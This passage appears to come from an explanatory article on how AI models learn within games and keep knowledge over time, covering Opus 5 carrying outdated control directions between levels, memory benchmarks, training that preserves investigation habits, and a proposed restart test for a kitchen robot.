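The worst mistakes came from relying on facts that were no longer true. One game reversed its left and right controls between levels, and in all three runs Opus 5 carried the old direction into the next level. In two runs, it then rewrote its program to require the direction as an input each time, and it adjusted quickly when the controls reversed again. In the third, it only changed the stored direction, and it made the same mistake on the following level.

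These runs show learning within a game. The models couldn't see their files from other games and never replayed a level, so we can't tell whether experience with one game helped with another, or whether a model could return to a game a week later and still play it well. Wu and colleagues cite another benchmark, CL-Bench, in which keeping the whole history worked better than several specialized memory systems. But a robot's history will eventually exceed what a model can read at once.

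Further training can preserve a better way of investigating. Jhaveri and colleagues trained models to imitate the behaviour that their prompts had produced, and the models then investigated better even without the prompts, including on the blicket test. The training did not preserve what a model had found out about a particular machine.

A tester could check whether a robot had kept what it learned about a kitchen by shutting it down, restarting it a week later with only its saved files, and comparing it with an identical robot that had no saved files. The tester could then replace the hob and see whether the saved files made the first robot slower to adapt than the second.
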